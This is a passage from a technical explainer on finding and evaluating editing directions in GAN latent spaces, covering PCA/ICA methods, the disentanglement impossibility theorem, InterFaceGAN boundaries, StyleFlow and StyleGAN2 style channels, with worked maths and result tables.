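The FID scores are weak evidence for that judgement. They compare the edited faces with the unedited ones, so an edit that did nothing would score best. A low score can therefore mean that the edits are clean, realistic or just weak, and FID does not measure which attributes changed. The random edits were also drawn from 500 components for PCA but only 20 or 100 for ICA. On a second, smaller GAN, PCA and ICA scored almost the same.

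ICA is also unlikely to help much in W, because Härkönen and colleagues found that the principal coordinates there are already nearly independent and nearly Gaussian. If independent Gaussian coordinates have equal variances, they remain independent under any rotation, so ICA cannot single out one set of axes. It can use only the small departures from a Gaussian shape, which may be unrelated to attributes such as glasses or smiles.

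Zhang and Schomaker applied ICA to the weights instead of the codes and required the directions to be orthogonal. On 100 generated faces, two judges preferred their method's smile and hair edits to SeFa's. This result is suggestive at most because the comparison used so few judges and attributes.

### Why large variance need not mean a human concept

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that disentangled factors cannot be recovered from unlabelled data without further assumptions. The difficulty with rotations is a special case of this result.

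Suppose the true factors are z₁ for age and z₂ for hair length, both independent standard Gaussians, and a generator G turns them into faces. Now define

$$\hat{z}_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad \hat{z}_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The rotated inputs are also independent standard Gaussians. A second generator that first undoes the rotation and then applies G therefore produces exactly the same distribution of faces, but each of its inputs mixes age with hair length. No number of unlabelled faces would be enough to determine which generator is the "true" one.

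The theorem extends this beyond Gaussians. For any z with at least two independent coordinates, infinitely many one-to-one maps f give f(z) the same distribution as z while making every coordinate of f(z) depend on every coordinate of z. One way to build such a map is to convert each coordinate to a Gaussian, rotate, and convert back. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that the result holds even with infinite data.

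Locatello and colleagues note that their theorem concerns arbitrary data and arbitrary models, and that real data may have structure a suitable method can exploit. The theorem rules out doing so without inductive biases, which are built-in preferences for some solutions over others. These biases have to suit both the model and the data.

GANSpace and SeFa have more to work with than a pile of images, because they start from one particular trained generator. But that only moves the question to why this generator's coordinates should suit human concepts. Imagine that an engineer multiplies the second coordinate of every w by 10 and divides the weights that read it by 10. Every picture stays exactly the same. The covariance matrix from the earlier example, however, changes to

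$$C' = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 20 \\ 20 & 200 \end{pmatrix}$$

In the original coordinates, the first principal direction is now about (0.71, 0.70) instead of (0.89, 0.45), so it adds more glasses for the same amount of ageing. SeFa's directions would generally change too, because the weights have changed. The direction of largest variance therefore depends partly on the units in which training happened to leave the codes. Both methods rely on the inductive bias of the architecture and training procedure, which favour some units over others. The pictures in *GANSpace* are evidence that this bias works well for pose and layout, but SeFa's trouble with eyeglasses shows that it doesn't work well for every attribute.

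Unsupervised disentanglement has also been unreliable in practice. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six VAE-based methods, seven data sets and 50 random seeds per setting. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. The researchers also found no reliable way to identify a good model without labels. The models were small and trained mostly on images of simple shapes and objects, so these percentages may not apply to StyleGAN.

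Researchers responding to the theorem generally accept it and look for assumptions under which it does not apply. The survey *Disentangled Representation Learning* (2022) attributes the partial success of unsupervised methods to biases already in their loss functions, and suggests that some form of supervision might be more effective than designing better biases.

A more ambitious answer comes from Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*. They prove that the factors can be recovered, up to their order and the scale on which each is measured, under two main conditions:

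- Each factor changes the image in its own direction. A small change in one factor moves the pixels at right angles to a small change in any other, at every point of the latent space.
- Every combination of factor values can occur, even if some are rare. The factors may be correlated.

Another, more technical condition concerns how the factors interact. In the rotation example, if a small step in age changes the pixels more than a small step in hair length, mixing the two by rotation destroys the right angle between their effects, so the first condition rules out the mixed version. If both steps change the pixels equally, rotation preserves the right angle. But if each factor has a limited range, the possible values fill a square, and rotating it by 45 degrees gives a diamond, which leaves out combinations where both mixed factors are extreme. The second condition then rules out the mixed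 version.

Simon and colleagues describe the first condition as a local, nonlinear analogue of PCA, which gives some support to the use of directions at right angles in GANSpace and SeFa. However, these methods impose right angles on directions in the codes, whereas the theorem requires them between the resulting changes in the pixels. In 720 training runs on synthetic data with three to nine factors, models trained towards the condition often came close to recovering the true factors, and models without it consistently failed. When the researchers removed a standard VAE's implicit tendency towards right angles, its average disentanglement score on a data set of simple 3D shapes fell from 0.53 to 0.18, where 1 is perfect.

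Simon and colleagues present this as a challenge to the impossibility claim, but it relies on the kind of extra assumption that Locatello and colleagues said was necessary. Photographs of faces probably violate both conditions. Ageing and glasses both alter the pixels around the eyes, so their effects need not be at right angles. A training set in which all the men have short hair, like the one Karras and colleagues imagined, lacks some combinations of factors. Even a method that recovered the factors perfectly would return them without names, so a person would still have to look at the pictures to find out which one was age.

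## Finding directions with labels: linear boundaries in InterFaceGAN

InterFaceGAN instead starts from a named attribute, such as smiling, and uses labelled images to find the direction that changes it. *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (Shen, Gu and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method a year before SeFa.

### The hyperplane hypothesis

A hyperplane is a flat boundary that divides a space in two, like a line in two dimensions or a plane in three. The hypothesis behind InterFaceGAN is that every yes-or-no attribute has such a boundary in latent space, with, for example, the codes of smiling faces on one side and those of unsmiling faces on the other.

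The unit vector n at right angles to the hyperplane is its normal. If the hyperplane passes through the origin, nᵀz is the distance of a code z from it, positive on one side and negative on the other. To use n as an editing direction, one also has to assume that the attribute's score s grows in proportion to this distance:

$$s(z) = \lambda\, n^T z$$

Since nᵀn = 1, moving the code by αn raises the score by λα, and no other step of the same length raises it more.

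The second assumption doesn't follow from the first, because a boundary could separate left-facing from right-facing heads perfectly even if the picture changed abruptly from one to the other. In practice, moving codes along the normal to the pose boundary turned the head continuously, although the labels were only "left" or "right". It also produced near-profile views, which were scarce in the training photographs.

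### Fitting the boundary

The researchers studied pose, smile, age, gender and eyeglasses in two generators, a Progressive GAN (PGGAN) trained on CelebA-HQ and a StyleGAN trained on FFHQ. The procedure is as follows:

1. Train an image classifier on CelebA's labels. It scores the smile, age, gender and eyeglasses, and locates five facial landmarks that show which way the head is turned.
2. Sample 500,000 latent codes, generate a face from each one, and score the faces.
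3. For each attribute, keep the 10,000 faces with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest.
4. Train a linear support vector machine (SVM) on a random 70% of these. An SVM looks for the hyperplane with the widest margin between two groups. Its inputs here are the latent codes, not the pictures.
5. Rescale the normal to length 1 and edit with z + αn.

The sample is large partly because PGGAN rarely generates faces with glasses. Keeping only the extremes avoids ambiguous faces, such as middle-aged ones, which the classifier often gets wrong.

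The labels can also come from people. The researchers marked 4,000 badly generated images by hand and trained an SVM on them. Moving codes along the resulting "quality" direction repaired some of the flaws.

### How well a flat boundary separates the codes

On PGGAN, each of the five boundaries put more than 95% of the held-out extreme faces on the correct side. On the 480,000 faces outside the two extreme groups, accuracy was lower, though still above 75%. Some of the difference comes from the classifier's unreliable labels for ambiguous faces. These faces also tend to lie close to the boundary, where a small error in its position puts them on the wrong side.

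A rough calculation shows that the two figures are compatible with a fairly loose linear relationship. Suppose that the classifier's score and the distance from the hyperplane are both Gaussian, with correlation ρ, and that the boundary splits the faces in half. It then classifies a fraction

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

of all faces correctly, which is 75% for ρ = 0.71. The 10,000 highest-scoring faces are the top 2% of the sample. With the same ρ, the boundary would get 99% of those right. The accuracy on extreme faces is therefore weak evidence that the attribute separates cleanly, and the lower figure is more informative.

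Even the lower figure could be misleading for eyeglasses. If fewer than a quarter of the faces wear them, always answering "no glasses" would also be right more than 75% of the time.

Boundaries in StyleGAN's W space separated the faces better than boundaries in its Z space or in PGGAN's input space. This agrees with the separation scores of Karras and colleagues.

### The angle between two normals

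The linear model also predicts when two attributes will be entangled. Let their scores be s₁ = λ₁n₁ᵀz and s₂ = λ₂n₂ᵀz. In a standard Gaussian latent space, z has mean zero and E[zzᵀ] is the identity matrix, so the covariance of the scores is

$$\text{Cov}(s_1, s_2) = \lambda_1 \lambda_2\, n_1^T\, \mathbb{E}[z z^T]\, n_2 = \lambda_1 \lambda_2\, n_1^T n_2$$

The two scores have standard deviations λ₁ and λ₂. Dividing their covariance by both gives their correlation, n₁ᵀn₂, which is the cosine of the angle θ between the normals.

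The same cosine determines the side effect of an edit. A step of length α along n₁ changes s₂ by αλ₂ cos θ. If older faces in the generator's output tend to wear glasses, the normals for age and glasses point partly in the same direction, and the age edit will add glasses.

The researchers checked this on PGGAN by comparing three sets of correlations: between attribute scores in the real training photographs, between scores in the generated faces, and between the normals. In all three, pose and smile were almost independent of the other attributes, while age, gender and eyeglasses were strongly correlated with one another. Older men were the most likely to wear glasses.

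The correlations between attributes in generated faces match those between the boundary normals, which supports the linear model. They also match the correlations in real faces, which indicates that PGGAN learned them from its training data and that the editing directions reflect them.

### Removing an unwanted attribute

If the normals are not at right angles, an editor can subtract from n₁ the part that points along n₂:

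$$n_1' = n_1 - (n_1^T n_2)\, n_2$$

Multiplying by n₂ᵀ gives n₂ᵀn₁' = n₁ᵀn₂ − n₁ᵀn₂ = 0, so a step along the new direction leaves the second score unchanged. InterFaceGAN calls this conditional manipulation.

The toy space from the introduction to entanglement is a convenient example. Its age score has the normal n₁ = (1, 0) and its glasses score has n₂ = (0.6, 0.8), so the cosine is 0.6. The projection gives

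$$n_1' = (1, 0) - 0.6\,(0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, -0.48)$$

This vector has length 0.8. Rescaling it to length 1 gives (0.8, −0.6), the direction that left the glasses score unchanged earlier. This direction keeps 80% of the original effect on age.

The rescaled direction keeps a fraction √(1 − cos²θ) of the original effect, which is 95% for a cosine of 0.3 and 44% for a cosine of 0.9. Longer steps can make up for the loss, but they move the code further from where it started, and a face moved very far from the boundary stops looking like the same person.

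To protect several attributes at once, the editor subtracts from n₁ its projection onto the subspace spanned by their normals. Subtracting the projection onto each normal in turn gives the same result only if the normals are at right angles.

In example pictures from PGGAN, the plain age direction tended to make women look male as they aged, and the projected direction largely prevented this. The researchers also added glasses while holding both age and gender steady. Projection protects only attributes that have a fitted boundary, so hair length, for example, can still change if nobody has fitted a boundary for it.

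### Re-scoring the edits

The researchers re-scored 2,000 generated faces after each edit. In PGGAN, the pose and smile edits had little effect on other attributes. The smile edit, for example, raised the smile score by 0.60 and changed no other score by more than 0.07. The other three attributes were much more entangled. The next table compares them across latent spaces, with the intended changes in bold.

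| Edit | Score that changes | PGGAN, Z | StyleGAN, Z | StyleGAN, W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | **Age** | **0.50** | **0.56** | **0.54** |
| | Gender | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| | Eyeglasses | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Gender | **Gender** | **0.59** | **0.45** | **0.45** |
| | Age | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| | Eyeglasses | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Eyeglasses | **Eyeglasses** | **0.24** | **0.40** | **0.41** |
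| | Age | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| | Gender | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.03 |

PGGAN's eyeglasses edit changed the gender score more than the eyeglasses score (0.37 against 0.24), probably because glasses are rare in PGGAN's output. If fewer than 10,000 of the 500,000 faces wore them, the "glasses" group must have included faces without any, and the SVM would have learned partly from whatever else those faces had in common, such as looking male.

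The figures also allow a test of the linear model. If all edits use the same step length, an attribute's change as a side effect, divided by its change when edited directly, should equal cos θ, so both attributes in a pair should give the same ratio. In PGGAN, the ratios for age and eyeglasses are close, at 0.19/0.50 = 0.38 and 0.08/0.24 = 0.33, but those for gender and eyeglasses are not close, at 0.37/0.59 = 0.63 and 0.08/0.24 = 0.33.

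One reason for the mismatch may be that classifier scores run only from 0 to 1. Moving a face towards "male" may bring it closer to the eyeglasses boundary without making glasses appear, in which case its eyeglasses score barely changes.

### Which layers carry the edit

In StyleGAN, the researchers also applied each normal to some layers only, as GANSpace does with its components. They divided the 18 layers into five groups and measured the change in the intended score for each:

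| Layers edited, in W | Pose edit | Smile edit | Age edit | Gender edit | Eyeglasses edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 0–1 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| 2–3 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| 4–5 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 6–7 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 8–17 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Layers 2 and 3 alone produce nearly the whole gender edit, and layers 0 and 1 produce most of the pose edit. The age edit is spread over more layers, probably because it involves face shape, skin and hair. The last ten layers hardly affect any of the five scores. They mainly control colour and texture, for which the researchers had no classifier.

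Editing only some layers can also help preserve a person's identity. The researchers measured identity change as the cosine distance between a face-recognition network's features before and after the edit. Ageing a face through all layers gave a distance of 0.28. Editing layers 6 and 7 alone gave about a third of the ageing effect but about a fifth of the identity change (0.06). Editing layers 2 and 3 gave almost the same amount of ageing, with three times the identity change (0.18).

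### Orthogonal normals that do not disentangle

In W, the normals of almost all of the five attributes are at right angles to each other, and most side effects are smaller than in Z. For example, ageing a face changes its gender score by only 0.03. But it still raises the eyeglasses score by 0.20, and glasses appear on the older faces in the example pictures.

Projection can't fix this when n₁ᵀn₂ is already about zero, because the formula subtracts almost nothing and leaves the direction almost unchanged. In Z the normals overlap, so projection does change the direction, and the researchers used it to age faces without adding glasses. They found this edit more appealing than the one in W, even though W is less entangled overall.

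The three-way comparison of correlations also breaks down in W. Age, gender and eyeglasses are correlated in FFHQ and in StyleGAN's generated faces, yet their normals in W are nearly orthogonal. There is no contradiction here, because codes in W are not a standard Gaussian. If they have covariance matrix C, the covariance of the scores becomes

$$\text{Cov}(s_1, s_2) = \lambda_1 \lambda_2\, n_1^T C\, n_2$$

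If the codes have the covariance matrix C from the PCA example, with entries 5, 2, 2 and 2, their scores along the orthogonal normals (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a correlation of 2/√10, or about 0.63. The distribution of the codes can therefore make attributes occur together in the generated faces, even when their normals are at right angles.

This accounts for the correlation between the scores but not for the glasses that appear during the edit. In the linear model, a step along n₁ changes s₂ by αλ₂n₂ᵀn₁, which is zero when the normals are orthogonal, whatever C is. The glasses are therefore evidence that the linear model fails. Shen and colleagues suggest that W may have encoded a combination such as "man with eyeglasses" as a separate style.

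A toy model shows how such a combination could fool a flat boundary. Let w₁ stand for age, w₂ for a taste for glasses and w₃ for gender (positive for men), all independent and symmetric around zero, and let

$$\text{glasses score} = w_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\, w_1 w_3$$

Glasses appear once the score passes 1. Ageing raises the score for men and lowers it for women, and these effects cancel out when the SVM fits a single boundary to everyone. By symmetry, the normal to the glasses boundary is (0, 1, 0), at right angles to the age normal (1, 0, 0).

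A man at (0, 0.5, 1) and a woman at (0, 0.5, −1) both start without glasses. If we age both by 2, the man's score rises from 0.5 to 1.5, so he gets glasses, while the woman's falls to −0.5, so she still has none. On average, ageing has added glasses. No projection onto the glasses normal would have prevented this, because the unwanted effect depends on the face.

Schaerf, Alfarano and Postma (2024), in *ColorwAI*, clean up a direction in another way. They wanted to recolour textile patterns with only slight changes to the shapes, and objected that an SVM's normal generally uses every coordinate of the code, including many that have little to do with colour. Their variant ranks the coordinates by how much each contributes to the classifier's decision, then trains a second classifier on only the top ones. They report better disentanglement than with plain InterFaceGAN. The method can remove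 uninformative coordinates, but it still gives one fixed vector for every image.

### StyleFlow: a different direction for each face

*StyleFlow* (Abdal, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) computes a separate edit for each face instead of using a fixed vector. It does this by learning how codes in W are distributed for any given set of attributes.

It relies on a normalizing flow, a neural network that turns Gaussian noise into samples from another distribution and can run exactly backwards. StyleFlow's flow is continuous: a network φ gives the velocity at which a point moves, depending on its position z, a time variable t and the attributes a:

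$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \phi(z, t, a)$$

A point starts as Gaussian noise z₀ at time t₀ and arrives as a code w at time t₁. Training adjusts φ to make the codes of sample faces as likely as possible given their attributes. The log-likelihood is

$$\log p(w \mid a) = \log \mathcal{N}(z_0; 0, I) - \int_{t_0}^{t_1} \text{Tr}\!\left(\frac{\partial \phi}{\partial z}\right) dt$$

where the trace term corrects for how much the flow stretches or compresses the space around the point.

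Abdal and colleagues trained the flow on 10,000 generated faces. They described each face with 17 numbers, nine for lighting and the rest for properties such as head angle, age, expression and glasses. An edit then takes three steps:

1. Run the flow backwards from w with the face's current attributes, which gives z₀.
2. Change the desired attribute, for instance age from 20 to 60, and run the flow forwards from the same z₀ to a new code w'.
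3. Apply w' only to the layers that suit the edit. For age these are layers 4–7, which fits InterFaceGAN's layer measurements.

The noise z₀ represents everything about the face that the attributes leave out, so holding it fixed is meant to preserve the person's identity. Training the flow on all the attributes together matters because, when the researchers trained it on one attribute at a time, a pose edit also altered identity and a gender edit also altered age.

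The same edit did turn out to need different vectors for different faces. The angle between them reached 36 degrees, whereas InterFaceGAN uses the same vector every time. The researchers retrained InterFaceGAN on the same data and compared the methods on generated faces after edits to lighting, pose and expression, one on top of the other:

| | InterFaceGAN | GANSpace | StyleFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
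| FID (lower is better) | 67.08 | 64.69 | 53.15 |
| Similarity to the original face | 0.895 | 0.902 | 0.941 |
| Recognised as the same person | 30% | 55% | 95% |

StyleFlow's edits also depended less on which other edits were made. The final pose differed by 1.64 on average between two sequences of edits with StyleFlow, compared with 10.18 with InterFaceGAN.

The comparison is not entirely even, because InterFaceGAN edited all layers and the researchers had to tune its edit strength by hand to match StyleFlow's. The choice of layers explains only part of the gap. Without layer selection, StyleFlow still scored 0.923 for similarity, and the recognition network accepted 90% of the faces. These percentages also exaggerate the difference, since a modest rise in similarity can push many faces past the network's threshold. For expression edits alone, GANSpace preserved identity slightly better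 than StyleFlow.

Most of StyleFlow's gain seems to come from adapting the direction to each face rather than from curving the path. Abdal and colleagues found that a straight path, still computed separately for each face, also beat the competing methods. They describe the assumption of a linear latent space as "a useful simplification that produces good results". Adapting the direction would also be necessary in the toy model with men and women, but the editor then needs attribute scores for every face.

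Linear boundaries are still used on newer generators related to diffusion models. In work on these generators, Wang, Morano and colleagues (2026) found in *Linear Probes Can Guide* that pushing a sample only along the normal to a classifier's boundary can achieve the desired classifier output without producing the corresponding change in the picture.

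## Controlling single style channels in StyleGAN2

GANSpace and InterFaceGAN both edit StyleGAN by moving a code in W, from which each layer computes new style values. Wu and colleagues instead changed StyleGAN2's style values directly, one at a time. They found that many individual values control one small, easily named feature, such as the greyness of the hair.

### From W to a single channel

If A_l is the matrix that turns w into layer l's style values, a step αn in W changes them, as in SeFa, by

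$$\Delta s = \alpha A_l\, n$$

Each entry of Δs is α times the dot product of n with one row of A_l, so it is zero only if n is at right angles to that row. For example, if w has two coordinates and the layer has three channels, with rows (0.9, 0.1), (0.4, 0.8) and (−0.3, 0.6), a step of length 1 along (1, 0) changes the three style values by 0.9, 0.4 and −0.3. No step changes only the first value, because n would have to be at right angles to both of the other rows, which is impossible in two dimensions when those rows are not parallel.

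StyleGAN2 has far more style values (9,088) than W has coordinates, so a direction in W generally alters every channel of every layer. Editing in W+ can confine the change to one layer but still generally alters all of that layer's channels. In S, the editor adds a number to one style value and leaves the other 9,087 unchanged, but the result is usually a combination of style values that no code in W would produce.

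A formula from Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Attribute-specific Control Units in StyleGAN for Fine-grained Image Manipulation*, helps explain why a single channel can have such a local effect. If F_i are the feature maps entering a convolution and K_{k,i} are its filters, changing the style values changes output map k approximately in proportion to

$$\sum_i \Delta s_i\,(K_{k,i} * F_i)$$

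where * stands for convolution. When only one Δs_i differs from zero, only one term remains, and it is large only around the places where F_i is active. A channel whose feature map lights up around the mouth will mostly change the mouth.

### Measuring disentanglement with DCI

To compare the latent spaces, Wu and colleagues used three scores that Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, had designed for synthetic images with known factors. One trains a predictor for each attribute j from the latent code and records how important each coordinate i was to the prediction, R_ij. The scores, known together as DCI, are:

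- Disentanglement: whether each coordinate matters for only one attribute.
- Completeness: whether each attribute depends on only one coordinate.
- Informativeness: how well the code predicts the attributes at all. Wu and colleagues measured this as classification accuracy.

For K attributes, the disentanglement of coordinate i is

$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{K} P_{ij} \log_K P_{ij}, \qquad P_{ij} = \frac{R_{ij}}{\sum_{k} R_{ik}}$$

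With two attributes, a coordinate scores 1 if it matters only for smiling, 0.53 if its importance is split 90/10 between smiling and glasses, and 0 if the split is even. The overall score is the average across coordinates, weighted by their importance. Completeness uses the same formula with coordinates and attributes swapped.

Wu and colleagues generated 500,000 faces and labelled them with 40 CelebA classifiers. They kept the 31 attributes that were neither too rare nor too common and, for each one, used only the top and bottom 2% of the faces.

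| Score | Z | W | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disentanglement | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Completeness | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| Informativeness | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The logarithm makes these scores higher than one might expect. With 31 attributes, a coordinate that matters equally for two of them still scores 0.80. S's score of 0.75 corresponds to an even split over about 2.4 attributes, compared with 4.9 for W's score and 10.7 for Z's. The typical coordinate of S is therefore much more specific than that of W, but it isn't tied to a single attribute.

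The comparison with W+ needed a different set of images, less natural faces each built from 18 unrelated W codes, and only 25 attributes were common enough in them to use. On these images W+ scored 0.54 for disentanglement and S scored 0.63, which is not comparable with the 0.75 in the table. Alaluf, Patashnik and colleagues (2022), in *Third Time's the Charm?*, tried the same construction on StyleGAN3 and judged the scores unreliable because the classifiers made mistakes on the unnatural faces. They did confirm that S scores higher than W. In the version of StyleGAN3 trained on aligned faces, S scored 0.89 for disentanglement and W scored 0.47.

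The style values are computed from w, so S contains no information about these faces that W lacks. The disentanglement and completeness scores used to compare the two spaces depend on the choice of axes, and Eastwood and Williams warn that these scores lose their meaning when the axes are arbitrary. InterFaceGAN doesn't edit along the axes of W, so a low score for those axes is weak evidence about its directions. The DCI scores are a good reason to try single coordinates of S, but comparing the methods requires a test on edited images.

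### Finding channels by image region

Wu and colleagues found usable channels in two ways. One starts from regions of the picture, such as the hair or the mouth:

1. Generate a face and compute, for each channel, a gradient map, which shows how strongly each part of the picture responds to a small change in that style value. The maps have a resolution of 32 × 32.
2. Run a segmentation network, which labels each part of the picture as hair, mouth, clothes and so on.
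3. For each region, keep the strongest part of the gradient map, cut to the same area as the region, and count how much of it falls inside. Dividing the count by the square of the region's area favours small regions, where a good overlap is harder to get by chance.
4. Repeat for 1,000 faces. A channel is "locally active" if the same region wins in most of them and the runner-up wins at most half as often.

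On FFHQ, this identified 1,871 of the 6,048 channels that act on feature maps (31%) as locally active. The share was lower for cars (15%) and bedrooms (8%). None of the 3,040 channels that convert features to colours were locally active; they change colour over large parts of the picture.

About 35% of the face channels act on clothes and 21% on hair, but only 1.4% on the eyes. Channels with local effects are not always useful. Wu and colleagues judged the ten most localised channels for each region and found that all ten made a meaningful change for eyebrows, seven for the mouth and four for ears. These counts are subjective and include channels with similar effects. The best channels are very specific. For the ears, separate channels control visibility, shape and earrings. *Motion Transfer-Enhanced StyleGAN for Generating Diverse Macaque Facial Expressions* (2025) reports that single channels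 control mouth opening and eye direction in a StyleGAN trained on monkeys. The researchers found these by trying channels by hand.

### Finding channels from a few examples

The other way starts from an attribute. The user supplies some faces that have it, say grey hair, and compares their style values with those of the whole population of generated faces. If channel u has mean μ_u and standard deviation σ_u in the population, an example with style value s_u deviates by

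$$\delta_u = \frac{s_u - \mu_u}{\sigma_u}$$

standard deviations. The channel's relevance is the size of the average deviation over the examples, divided by the spread of the deviations:

$$\theta_u = \frac{|\text{mean}(\delta_u)|}{\text{sd}(\delta_u)}$$

With three grey-haired faces as examples, a channel with deviations of 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2 has a relevance of 2/0.2 = 10. A channel with deviations of 0, 3 and 3 has the same average deviation but a relevance of only about 1.2, because one of the faces has an ordinary value in that channel.

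The ranking can't separate an attribute from others that often occur with it. People with grey hair also tend to have wrinkles and glasses, so the channels for those attributes may deviate too. Wu and colleagues therefore used 1,000 examples per attribute at first and checked the top 30 channels by eye.

They then tested how few examples a search needs, using sideburns, smiles and grey hair. They counted a search as successful if a channel they had already verified was among the top five. With 20 examples, and the search limited to channels locally active in the right region, more than 92% of searches succeeded. This is far fewer examples than InterFaceGAN's 20,000 faces per attribute, but the method only works for attributes that have a suitable channel. *Attribute-Specific Manipulation Based on Layer-Wise Channels* (2023) describes a method that ranks channels using the gradients of attribute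 classifiers and needs 20 to 50 examples.

### Attributes that have no channel of their own

Wu and colleagues set aside 14 of CelebA's 40 attributes because they were too rare in the generated faces, too subjective (such as "attractive") or too close to the average face. They found at least one single-channel control for 16 of the remaining 26. Smiling, lipstick and grey hair had one channel each, and eyeglasses had four. Bangs had eight, each giving a different hairstyle. The 16 include earrings, although the earrings channel also affects gender.

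The ten attributes without a channel include "young", "chubby", "high cheekbones" and "big lips". For "young", the search found separate channels for wrinkles, grey hair and eyeglasses. Wu and colleagues conclude that age can only be changed through several channels together. This is plausible, because ageing changes a face's skin, hair and shape, and one style value scales one feature map. It also fits the layer measurements for InterFaceGAN, in which the age edit was spread over more layers than the other edits.

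So "young" is a composite concept. CelebA has one label for it, but no single style channel in the generator controls it. An editor who wants grey hair without glasses may prefer separate channels. Someone who wants a convincing older face has to decide which channels to combine and in what proportions. InterFaceGAN's age direction sets the combination automatically, and that combination includes glasses.

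However, an attribute on the list of ten may still have a channel. The search by image region found one for arched eyebrows and one for bushy eyebrows, which are both on the list. Some of the other failures may come from the labels. For example, big lips are correlated with skin colour in FFHQ, so the average of the big-lipped examples differs from the population in skin colour as well as lips.

### Attribute Dependency

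To compare edits from different methods, Wu and colleagues introduced Attribute Dependency (AD), which measures how much an edit changes attributes other than its target. It uses a classifier's logit, the raw score before conversion to a probability. Probabilities level off near 0 and 1, so they would hardly register a change from light to strong lipstick. If Δl_i is the change in the logit for attribute i and σ(l_i) is that logit's standard deviation over many generated faces, then

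$$\text{mean-AD} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|A|-1} \sum_{i \in A \setminus t} \frac{|\Delta l_i|}{\sigma(l_i)}\right]$$

where A is the set of attributes, t is the target, and the expectation is over edited images. Max-AD takes the largest term instead of the average. Wu and colleagues print the formula without the absolute value, but Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *SC2GAN*, state it with absolute changes, and otherwise opposite side effects would cancel out.

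Suppose an edit adds grey hair and also changes three other logits:

| Attribute | Change in logit | Standard deviation | Normalised change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | +0.6 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Smile | −0.5 | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| Lipstick | +0.4 | 4.0 | 0.1 |

The mean-AD is 0.2 and the max-AD is 0.3. With signs, the average would be only 0.07.

A weaker edit tends to have weaker side effects, so the methods have to be compared at the same edit strength. Wu and colleagues adjusted α separately for each image until the target logit changed by 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 standard deviation. They also included unedited copies of the faces with slightly different hair and skin texture, because these differences alone change the classifiers' scores a little.

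The comparison covered gender, grey hair and lipstick, the attributes for which GANSpace, InterFaceGAN and StyleSpace all had a direction. StyleSpace's single channels had the lowest mean-AD for all three attributes at every strength tested, and also lower max-AD. They also changed the person's identity least, as measured by a face-recognition network. In the example pictures, InterFaceGAN's grey-hair edit added wrinkles, GANSpace's edit aged the rest of the face, and the single channel changed only the hair.

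The test covered only attributes for which all three methods had a direction, which excluded those on which a single channel does worst, such as age. It also used the same 3,000 images for every method, and the search for α had succeeded on all of them. If a channel was too weak to change a face by the required amount, the test left that face out, so the failure did not affect the score.

### How often a single channel is enough

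Later studies counted these failures. Wang and colleagues tried to shift 3,000 faces by one standard deviation towards each of three attributes, and recorded how many reached the target and still looked realistic. They also measured region purity, the share of the squared pixel change that falls inside the intended region. Their method, "control units", edits a small group of channels and adjusts the matching feature maps to cover the region better.

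| Attribute | Method | Success rate | Region purity | Mean-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangs | InterFaceGAN (W) | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| | StyleSpace | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.25 |
| | Control units | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.20 |
| Bushy eyebrows | InterFaceGAN (W) | 0.96 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| | StyleSpace | 0.84 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| | Control units | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Black hair | InterFaceGAN (W) | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
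| | StyleSpace | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| | Control units | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.14 |

The single channel was more precise than InterFaceGAN. When InterFaceGAN edited a face to have bushy eyebrows, only 5% of the change was in the eyebrows. But the single channel failed more often, especially on black hair.

The gap is much wider for attributes that involve the whole face. In *Exploring Gradient-based Multi-directional Controls in GANs*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) started from faces near a classifier's boundary and counted an edit as correct only if it flipped the target label and no other. StyleSpace succeeded in 74% of smile edits and InterFaceGAN in 90%. The rates were 8% and 59% for gender, and 0.3% and 56% for age. The age result is unsurprising because Wu and colleagues had found no channel for age. However, they had listed a channel for gender, and it worked in their pictures.

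That channel's position may explain this. It belongs to a 32 × 32 pixel layer fed by layer 7 of the W+ code. In InterFaceGAN's measurements on the original StyleGAN, layers 2 and 3 produced nearly all of the gender edit, and layers 6 and 7 almost none. The channel may therefore change finer cues, such as beard and hairstyle, without changing the shape of the face enough to change the classifier's result. Both follow-up studies were promoting rival methods, but they agree that an edit with a low AD can still fail often.

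Using a few channels together is a compromise. *Generative Fields* (2025) reports that pose and expression edits in StyleGAN2 depend mainly on the same few channels out of 4,928, which suggests that such groups can be small. StyleCLIP, which derives its edits from text, also combines channels of S. *GeoNaviDiff* (2026) reports that inversion and the generator's fixed range of images still limit these fine controls on real photographs, and it aims to transfer the controls to the features of diffusion models.

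## Turning text into StyleGAN edits with CLIP

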